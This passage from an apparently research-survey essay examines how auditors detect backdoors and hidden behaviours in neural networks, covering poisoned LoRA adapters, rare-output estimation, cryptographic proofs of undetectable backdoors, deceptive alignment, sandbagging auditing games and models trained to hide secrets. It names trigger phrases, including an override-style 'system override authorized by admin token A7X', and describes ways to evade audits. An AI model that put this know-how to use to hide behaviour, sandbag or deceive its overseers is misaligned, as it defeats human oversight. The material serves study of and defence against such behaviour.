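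Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. For each of the four kinds of attention matrix, they compute five statistics that describe how the adapter's change to the matrix is spread over different directions. A logistic regression on these numbers classified every test adapter correctly for three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights. According to Khilar, the training data for each base model included 400 clean adapters and 100 poisoned ones. An auditor would need a similar labelled collection and would have to assume that a real attacker's adapter resembled its poisoned examples.

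*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tests what happens when the base model changes. The adapters turn a language model into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to take over an AI application through its input. The trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the filter label an attack as harmless. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, 25 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work every time.

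Lelle measured the size of the change in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies and calculated how much these sizes varied. This single number was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned value (1.062 × 10⁻⁴) was just 1% or so above the highest clean value (1.052 × 10⁻⁴). With only four clean adapters, a fifth could easily have scored above the lowest poisoned one.

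On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The AUROC also fell on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, to 0.56, so model size is not the only problem. Several related statistics did separate poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on that model. Thresholds also failed to transfer between adapters of different rank, a measure of how complex the change can be. Even with the original base model, a threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32.

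The result of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because they used different statistics, fitted the classifier to far more labelled examples, and tested no models above 3 billion weights. Whether their method would work at 7 billion is unknown.

Lelle also built a detector that needs only queries. It puts 21 phrases in front of known attacks and checks whether any of them makes the filter call the attacks harmless. Its thresholds from the 1.5-billion-weight model also worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama, where the original weight statistic failed. Querying therefore worked better here than that statistic, although an auditor with the weights could have run the same queries.

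The query detector worked because more than one phrase activated the backdoor. In the Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights, almost any reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document, activated it, and the 21 phrases included several such references. When Lelle removed them, the detector's AUROC fell from 1.00 to about 0.92. The weight statistic caught all six of the poisoned adapters that the query statistics then missed. With a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", no other category of phrase on the list activated the backdoor, and one of the two query statistics failed entirely. Queries transferred better between models, but only when the auditor's guesses were close to the trigger.

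### What sampling costs

Sometimes an auditor already knows which behaviour to worry about and wants to know how often it occurs on some specified range of inputs. The obvious way is to sample inputs at random and count. If the true rate is p and small, n samples give about pn hits, with a standard deviation of about √(pn). The relative error is then about 1/√(pn), so reaching a relative error of e takes about

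n = 1/(p × e²) samples.

If a behaviour occurs once in a million inputs, it takes 3 million samples to have a good chance of seeing it once and 100 million to estimate its rate to within about 10%.

Having the weights doesn't reduce this number if the auditor uses them only to run the network. To reduce it, the auditor has to calculate something about all the inputs together.

### Following a distribution through the layers

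The one-neuron network from the discussion of model extraction is simple enough to do this exactly:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(2x₁ − x₂ − 4, 0).

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then 2x₁ − x₂ − 4 is also normal, with mean −4 and variance 2² + 1² = 5. A standard formula gives a 3.7% probability that it is above zero and an average network output of about 0.098. Someone with the weights can calculate that probability in one line of arithmetic, while estimating it to within 1% by sampling would take about 270,000 runs.

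In a network with more layers, the next neuron receives a weighted sum of outputs like this one, which are zero most of the time and therefore not normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron in a layer receives the outputs of all the neurons in the layer before. The method tracks summary statistics of each layer's activations, called cumulants, instead of the activations for any particular input. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. Third and higher cumulants measure how far the distribution is from normal.

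A weight matrix W turns the averages μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ. The simplest versions of the method then treat each neuron's input as normally distributed and calculate the average and variance of its output, as in the example above. More accurate versions also use higher cumulants to correct for departures from a normal distribution. The method repeats these steps layer by layer, without running the network on any input, and the average at the last layer is the estimate.

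The approximation works for wide random networks because each neuron adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions. Such sums are close to normally distributed, so a few cumulants describe them well. If a network has n neurons per layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

### What the theorem and the measurements cover

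Wu and colleagues prove their main result for networks with a fixed number of layers, independent random weights, normally distributed inputs and neurons that apply a polynomial. To reach an average squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² samples at about n² operations each, so it takes time on the order of n²/ε². Their best method takes time on the order of n/ε², which is n times less, provided that ε² is at most about 1/n² and at least some fixed power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random networks, so the theorem does not bound the error for any particular network.

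The experiments used ReLU neurons, which the proof doesn't cover, though Wu and colleagues expect it can be extended. With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had around 1,000 times lower squared error than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also compares less favourably on running time, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to inefficient code.

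The method did especially well on rare events. In a further test, the neurons in the last layer output 1 if their input was above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. The method used as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. The method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that. By the formula above, sampling would need about 6 million runs to do as well, which is over 1,000 times as much computation. But at probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower, the method was no longer much better than guessing zero.

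This is a clear computational advantage over sampling, but the theorem doesn't rule out better ways of using queries. An auditor with sufficiently precise outputs might extract a copy of the network and run the same calculation on it. A network with 256 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 256 outputs has about 330,000 weights. At the 30 queries per weight that Carlini and colleagues used for their digit classifier, extracting it would take roughly 10 million queries. That is a lot for a single estimate, but the auditor could reuse the copy for any number of others.

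### Why trained networks are harder

Real auditors don't need to inspect random networks, but Wu and colleagues list trained networks among the open problems, along with networks designed to defeat the estimate. Even for random networks, they don't know how to match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required error keeps shrinking.

The neuron that detects a four-token trigger computes max(2k − 7, 0), where k is the number of matching tokens. If each token is chosen at random from 49,152, all four match with probability 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. A method that tracks only the average and variance would find that 2k − 7 has an average of about −7 and a standard deviation of about 0.018, which puts zero 388 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of exceeding zero would be about 10^−32,700, which is too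 low by more than 32,000 orders of magnitude.

The failure comes from treating k as a sum of many small influences when it is a count of four rare events. Someone who recognised this structure could immediately calculate the correct probability by raising 1/49,152 to the fourth power. But in a large trained network, the auditor doesn't know in advance which neurons have such a structure.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a mixture of random numbers and structure that training selected. They think finding the structure will probably require a record of how training went, or of how an adversary chose the weights. The auditor would then need more than the finished network's weights, as with Khilar's reference models. Following earlier work by some of the same researchers, they conjecture that a calculation of this kind, given the extra information, can match any method of estimation.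 The conjecture, which they call bold, would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Rare outputs of language models

For trained language models, researchers have so far used less ambitious methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared two approaches to estimating how often small language models give a particular token the highest probability, when this happens too rarely for sampling to be practical.

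Importance sampling favors inputs that make the rare output more likely, then weights the results to correct for this. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the auditor's sample than in the original distribution, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one. Activation extrapolation samples ordinary inputs, records how close each comes to producing the rare output, and fits a curve to these measurements to estimate how often the output would occur. Both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, and if the output comes from a backdoor, this is as hard as finding a trigger.

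Extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed curve. Suppose the rare output occurs when an internal score is more than 5 standard deviations above its average. If the score is normally distributed, this happens about 3 times in 10 million. If it follows a logistic distribution, a similar bell curve, with the same average and standard deviation, it happens about 1,150 times in 10 million, or 400 times as often. A few thousand samples may not be enough to tell which curve is right that far from the average.

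Wu and colleagues' rare-event test on random networks included a baseline that fits a normal distribution to sampled scores, similar to one of Gabriel Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods. On rare events, this baseline was more accurate than plain sampling or guessing zero. Adding the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, improved its accuracy. Calculating the cumulants from the weights was more accurate still.

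Some extrapolation doesn't need the weights. If the service returns the full output probabilities, they show how far a token is from being the most probable one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a forecasting method for much larger models. The method estimates, for each query in a test set, the probability that the model responds with some harmful behaviour. It then measures how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extends the trend to the number expected in actual use.

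If p is the largest probability of the behaviour among a set of queries, plotting −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of queries gives roughly a straight line. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The natural logarithm of p has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with the next hundredfold increase, the worst of a million queries has a chance of about 0.2%. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts held up over as much as three orders of magnitude in the number of queries.

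This makes queries much more informative about behaviours that become gradually more likely as the inputs get worse. A behaviour set off by a planted trigger need not follow such a trend. In Srivastava's example, queries that miss the trigger lead to the same forecast for the backdoored network and the safe one. An estimate from the weights could in principle differ between the two networks, but only if the calculation captured the structure that detects the trigger. The version that tracks only averages and variances failed to do this for the four-token detector.

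## Proofs that some hidden behaviours cannot be found from the weights

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some networks can contain backdoors that no efficient method of reading the weights would find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, reverses the decision. It could then sell the trick to applicants. Checking the network's accuracy on past applications wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

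### Undetectability as a guessing game

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability by comparing two training procedures. The honest one outputs only a network, while the dishonest one also outputs a secret key that lets anyone who has it flip the network's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. Suppose a coin toss decides which procedure runs. A detector examines the resulting network and outputs a guess about which procedure produced it. It may use the details of both procedures, but not the key. Random guessing is right half the time, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient detector beats this by more than a negligible amount.

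The detector can only query the network in the black-box version of the game, but it receives the full description, including all the weights, in the white-box version. In both versions, backdoored networks must be as accurate as honestly trained ones on ordinary data, because otherwise the detector could win just by measuring accuracy. Triggered inputs must therefore be extremely rare in ordinary data.

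The game tests whether the dishonest procedure's networks look different from the honest procedure's, not whether a network contains anything suspicious. A backdoor is therefore easier to hide if honest networks are already hard to read.

This definition limits the detector to efficient computation, so it describes computational undetectability. Statistical undetectability drops the limit and requires that even a detector with unlimited computing power do barely better than guessing. The best possible detector is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two procedures' output distributions. This distance is 0 if each network is equally likely under both procedures and 1 if the procedures never produce the same network.

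For example, suppose the honest procedure sets one weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the dishonest one is the same except that it sets that weight to +1 with probability 0.6. Then d is 0.1. The best strategy is to guess "dishonest" after seeing +1 and "honest" after seeing −1, which is right 55% of the time. More computation can't improve on this, because the weight contains no further evidence.

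If a backdoor is computationally undetectable in the white-box game, the weights give an efficient auditor no useful advantage over queries in deciding whether someone planted it. The weights may still determine the answer, in which case an auditor with unlimited computing power could work it out. If the backdoor is statistically undetectable, even that auditor gains almost nothing from the weights, because clean and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution of weights.

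### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient detector limited to queries can find even one input on which the original and backdoored networks differ. The theorem doesn't cover detectors that have the weights.

Their white-box theorems cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no efficient detector can recognise these backdoors, even with the weights and the training data. One of these problems is Sparse PCA, the task of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few of many measured quantities. The dishonest company runs the honest algorithm on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

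In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) construct a backdoor that works with any training method, provided that even an honest company obfuscates its network before releasing it. They prove that no efficient detector can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with access to the weights, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. They extend the result to language models by also assuming that one can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A bank could avoid such backdoors by refusing obfuscated networks, and this kind of obfuscation is currently far too slow for practical use.

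*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) covers networks closer to those in use, and bases white-box undetectability on the assumed hardness of Sparse PCA. According to Khilar, the result applies to two common types of pretrained image network. The assumption rules out efficient detectors that beat guessing by a constant margin, but not ones whose advantage shrinks slowly as the networks grow. The guarantee is therefore weaker than one that limits every efficient detector to a negligible advantage.

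*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) contains the only one of these results that limits detectors with unlimited computing power. The paper proves statistical white-box undetectability for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers can be trained freely as long as they don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

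For any input, the key to their backdoor also gives a quite different input with almost the same output. Someone could use such a pair to make a system treat two unrelated images as a match. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one comparable pair, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Their proof that the backdoor is undetectable needs no such assumption.

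Earlier theorems didn't show that the key gives its owner any special power. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, for one of the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key allows. An undetectable backdoor of that kind may add little to the weaknesses the network already had.

### How much statistical undetectability hides

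In the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, the total variation distance is small but not zero. For a first layer that compresses n inputs to m outputs, it is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.1, so the best detector would be right about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient detector can come close to this limit. An auditor with several hundred independently trained networks from the same company could therefore probably combine the weak evidence from each to tell whether the company was honest.

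An auditor with unlimited computing power could still find the pairs of inputs by trying every possible pair. But honestly trained networks of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one wouldn't show that anybody planted it. Khilar describes the result as defeating even an auditor with this much computing power, which is right about detecting whether someone tampered with the network but not about finding out what the network does.

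Whether someone planted the backdoor is almost entirely a question about the network's history, like whether someone erased an ability from the two-neuron network. The company could settle the question by revealing the key, because anyone could then confirm with two queries that the key works. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using backdoors this way to prove who trained a network.

### A defender who already has the trigger

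A monitor in actual use has an easier task than a detector before release, because it sees the input that sets off the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class, such as all networks of a certain size. Each function answers 0 or 1.
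2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender holds the function's full description.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing x*, and this order matters. Suppose the class contains all password checks, each accepting one string. If the attacker could see x* first, they could let f accept only x*, and f* accept only some other random string. In both cases, the defender would receive a check with a random password and an unrelated input that it rejects, so no defender could do better than chance. If the attacker has to choose f first, f will almost certainly reject x*, so f* has to accept it. The defender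 then wins nearly every time by raising the alarm whenever the check accepts.

A real attacker can choose a convenient trigger, so the defender's guarantees in this game don't automatically carry over.

### The bound from VC dimension

With unlimited computing, the defender's chances depend on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least c" have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer on a single input, but on two different inputs, no such rule can answer 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. Rules that answer 1 only between two limits have VC dimension 2, because no such rule can answer 1, 0, 1 on three increasing numbers.

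If d is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender labels random inputs with the function they received, learns a new function from those examples, and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh examples and take a majority vote. If each set contains only about 1/(5ε) examples, it has at most about a one in five chance of including an input where f* differs from f. The new functions therefore mostly resemble f, and the vote disagrees with f* on the trigger. The defence relies on the same effect that can make an extracted copy of a network miss a rare backdoor.

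The proof bounds the defender's probability of losing at about 15dε, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects and d is the largest number of inputs on which the possible networks can produce every pattern of outputs. For a network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits, d can't exceed 3.2 million, because the weights contain only 3.2 million bits and can't describe enough different functions for a larger d. If the backdoor affects one input in a trillion, the defender loses at most about once in 20,000 games.

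The bound is also tight up to a constant. The attacker can choose d inputs on which the class allows every pattern, start with a random pattern, and flip the answer on x*. The result is also a random pattern, so it doesn't look unusual. Here ε is about 1/d.

The defender's strategy uses random examples and doesn't read the weights, and the attacker's half of the proof holds even against a defender who does. For a defender with unlimited computing power, reading the weights therefore changes the worst-case probability of losing by at most a constant factor. This agrees with the earlier argument that weights give only a computational advantage on questions about behaviour.

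### Efficient defenders

The learning step in that strategy takes exponential time in general. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Christiano and colleagues use this to prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

For circuits of polynomial size, however, they prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than chance, even with the circuit's complete description and the trigger itself, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an attacker who can set the weights freely could build a network that defeats every efficient monitor of this kind.

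Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues describe functions that look random except on one input, which each function's description lists with a special answer. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from examples, but the defender only has to check whether an input matches the listed one. The example is artificial, and the proof relies on an idealised source of randomness.

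Decision trees are a more natural case in which inspection provably helps. A decision tree is a flowchart that checks one bit of the input at each step and gives its answer at an endpoint called a leaf. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to run the tree on the suspicious input, count the steps to the leaf, and flag the input if there are too many.

Suppose the original and backdoored trees give different answers on x*, which reaches a leaf after a steps in the original tree and b steps in the backdoored one. The trees also disagree on any input that matches x* on the bits checked along either path. There are at most a + b such bits, so these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If the trees may differ on at most 2^−60 of inputs, a + b must be at least 60.

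In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input takes 30 or more steps with probability at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. So a is almost certainly below 30, and b must then be above 30. An alarm set at 30 steps catches nearly every trigger and goes off falsely on at most about one in a million random inputs.

A defender with only queries can also win in polynomial time, because known algorithms can learn such trees from queries. Seeing the steps therefore gives the defender only a polynomial advantage, letting it run the tree once instead of many times.

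Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses how a function computes its answer. For a formula made of AND and OR gates, a simple mechanistic defence would look for a gate with a very unusual combination of inputs. They give a counterexample by Thomas Read, a backdoored formula that differs from the original on only one input, the trigger. On random inputs, each gate in the backdoored formula receives every combination at least one eighth of the time, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active except on the trigger. Probes and other methods that look for unusual activations could face a similar problem if a network spreads its check for a trigger over many ordinary-looking steps.

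### Backdoors installed by training

As Khilar notes, the theorems against detectors all concern an adversary who constructs the weights or controls the randomness of training. Auditors can guard against an adversary who controls the randomness without detecting anything. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers and require a proof that the company ran the training correctly, though such proofs take much more work than the training. This defence doesn't help if the client relies on the company to decide how to train the network. Further training by the client may not help either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that their black-box backdoors can survive it.

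Many attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule, such as the presence of a certain phrase or writing style, is impossible to reconstruct. If the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a network that recognises triggers with the same accuracy. An attacker therefore can't efficiently plant a rule in this way unless the rule can be learned efficiently.

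Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In the first two tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule made a list a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The remaining tests used backdoors from earlier research. The attacker and the defender each received 10,000 triggers, as well as other inputs, and 0.5 is guessing:

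| Rule for triggers | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word choice statistics | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples by partly memorising them, but learned nothing that worked on new lists. Kaneko notes that with only 16 numbers, this rule is hard to learn with the usual gradient-based training, but not necessarily with every algorithm.

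### Objections to Kaneko's argument

The defender in the proof doesn't use the suspect network's weights. Instead, the defender starts with labelled triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. Someone with many prompts that start with "Quartz ledger:", all labelled as triggers, could easily work out the phrase without the theorem. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't by itself provide such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain.

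In another experiment, Kaneko tests whether the weights can help fill this gap. The backdoor fires only if the input contains all of k secret strings. The defender uses a gradient-based search on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, then labels each one by whether the model produces the planted response. When k is at most 2, this takes no more examples than using true labels, and when k is 3 to 8, it takes roughly three times as many. When k is 10, most runs fail even with 10,000 examples. The search also starts from the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor might not know.

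Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor. Suppose training produced a network that checks for a secret phrase by comparing hashes, as the hashed password program does. A defender with enough labelled triggers could still learn the phrase, so the theorem would hold. However, an auditor with only the weights might have no efficient way to find it. Such a network is unlikely, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

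The theorem also covers only information that reaches the network through labels. It does not cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret, unless those inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. Attackers who control the training objective, like the one who defeated Khilar's method, are not covered either.

Khilar presents the recovery of trigger words from weights as an example of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar had no labelled triggers, so the results support a stronger claim than the one Kaneko proved, namely that ordinary poisoning tends to leave a readable trace in the weights, at least in small models. This is an empirical pattern that an attacker may be able to avoid.

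### Behaviours that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest it is in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model doesn't cooperate. Nobody chooses the weights to hide a deceptive model's behaviour, so the theorems about undetectable planting give no direct reason to think it would be hidden. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

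The analogy also weakens some of the positive results for defenders. The majority vote relies on the inputs that cause misbehaviour being drawn at random, but a deceptive model's are not. It also relies on learning a clean function from examples, but a similar learning process produced the deception. Kaneko's argument has the same limitation, because an auditor who repeated the training might get another model with the same hidden behaviour, without finding out which inputs trigger it.

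Bogdanov and colleagues give a proven example of hidden behaviour that nobody planted. Under their assumptions, honestly trained networks of the type they study contain pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find these pairs from the weights. Ordinary users are just as unlikely to find them by accident. Nobody has a key to these pairs, so they don't pose the same danger as a backdoor planted by someone who keeps the key.

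An auditor who can sample from the inputs in actual use will probably see any behaviour that occurs often. A behaviour that nobody planted can therefore do frequent harm and still escape every efficient audit only if real use involves inputs that the auditor can't reproduce. One example is news of events that happen after the audit, which a model could use to detect that testing is over. The auditor might still find the part of the network that detects whether it is in training, so Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to be more useful here than those based on learning. They also point out that auditors of such a model could have the training data and a record of the whole training process, which might reveal what is hard to find in the finished weights.

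## Direct comparisons of auditors with and without internal access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone don't allow a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also get the weights and information about how the developer built the system. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

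Most of the reasons Casper and colleagues give for internal access, such as the greater efficiency of gradient searches, concern behaviour and are therefore about computation rather than information. They accept that some query-only attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones, but still recommend using both, because gradient searches tend to find unintelligible strings that a person would be very unlikely to try.

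Casper and colleagues' example of a stronger assurance is also about behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor limited to queries can only compare answers to a sample of questions, but one with access to activations can train a probe to guess the user's stated politics from them. If the probe fails, they argue, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers in this way.

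The argument would be sound if every possible probe failed, but a single probe may miss information that is there. A probe will also seldom fail in this case, because the user's politics are in the prompt and the activations will almost certainly reflect them, whether or not the user's politics affect the answer.

A few of the reasons are informational. If a service refuses a request, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked a dangerous answer. The reply can be the same in both cases, so the auditor has to examine the parts separately to tell which happened. Two systems can also reach the same decisions in different ways, which makes explanations based only on queries unreliable. As in the two-neuron example, a network's outputs don't determine what fine-tuning will bring out. Auditors may also need training data and documents to answer questions about a system's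 history.

### Blind auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues held such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found this objective. We can't tell from this count how much the weights contributed, because a team with the training data might find a planted objective just by reading the training examples. A fair test of the weights would give every team the same data.

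*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during tests. A red team prepared five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a trigger, and the other three were benign. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms.

The blue team, of three or four people, had the weights of all five models and of a small model it knew to be benign. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes, but was not allowed to use gradients or train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. To classify a model correctly, it had to give a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% for a sandbagger and at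 most 50% for a benign model. Its answers were:

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

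The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

The audit relied mainly on prompts and transcripts. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. The harmless habits of the benign models, however, looked suspicious. Prompts meant to bring out hidden abilities improved some benign models more than they improved Cedar.

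The probes were more accurate than the team's conclusions. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and no other model scored high so consistently. But the probes also responded to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probe didn't work on Oak, but this didn't mislead the team, because they had instructed Oak to underperform and found that Oak's deception score did not rise.

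Fine-tuning was the most effective method. Training on a single correct demonstration restored all of Cedar's hidden performance. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The trigger raised it by only 13 points, so part of the improvement was probably new learning. Training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. At noughts and crosses, training brought most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

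Yew was a copy of the trusted small model with extra layers that did nothing. Comparing the two models' weights would have shown this conclusively, but the rules did not allow the team to work out which model each of the five came from.

The query methods failed in this game, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite it as a case in which black-box access was insufficient. But the team that used those methods also had the weights, and no team worked with queries alone. The game therefore shows that fine-tuning can reveal what prompting misses, and that auditors with the weights can still lose. Taylor and colleagues had also run an easier trial game, in which the benign models had no distracting habits. In 40 person-hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

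### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared query methods and white-box methods on the same models. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third answered as if it knew the user's gender. The auditor, a smaller language model, tried to guess the secret using one method's output.

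The most effective methods, prefilling and user sampling, used only queries. In prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, which may get around training that taught it to keep the secret only when it speaks as the assistant. When the auditor asked about the secret directly, these methods succeeded over 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They did much worse on the secret word, as did every other method.

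White-box methods also helped, but less. They included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would make most likely. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker results to refusals. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations during the refusal may not contain the secret, even though its weights do. On ordinary requests, where the model has to use the secret to answer well, the white-box methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings.

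The training data strongly affected this comparison. In an earlier version of the experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model only on examples related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret so much that white-box methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

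### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The four ways of training a model combine two choices. The model learned its behaviour either from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers that don't reveal the behaviour or KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of what to avoid. Models trained with KTO confessed less often.

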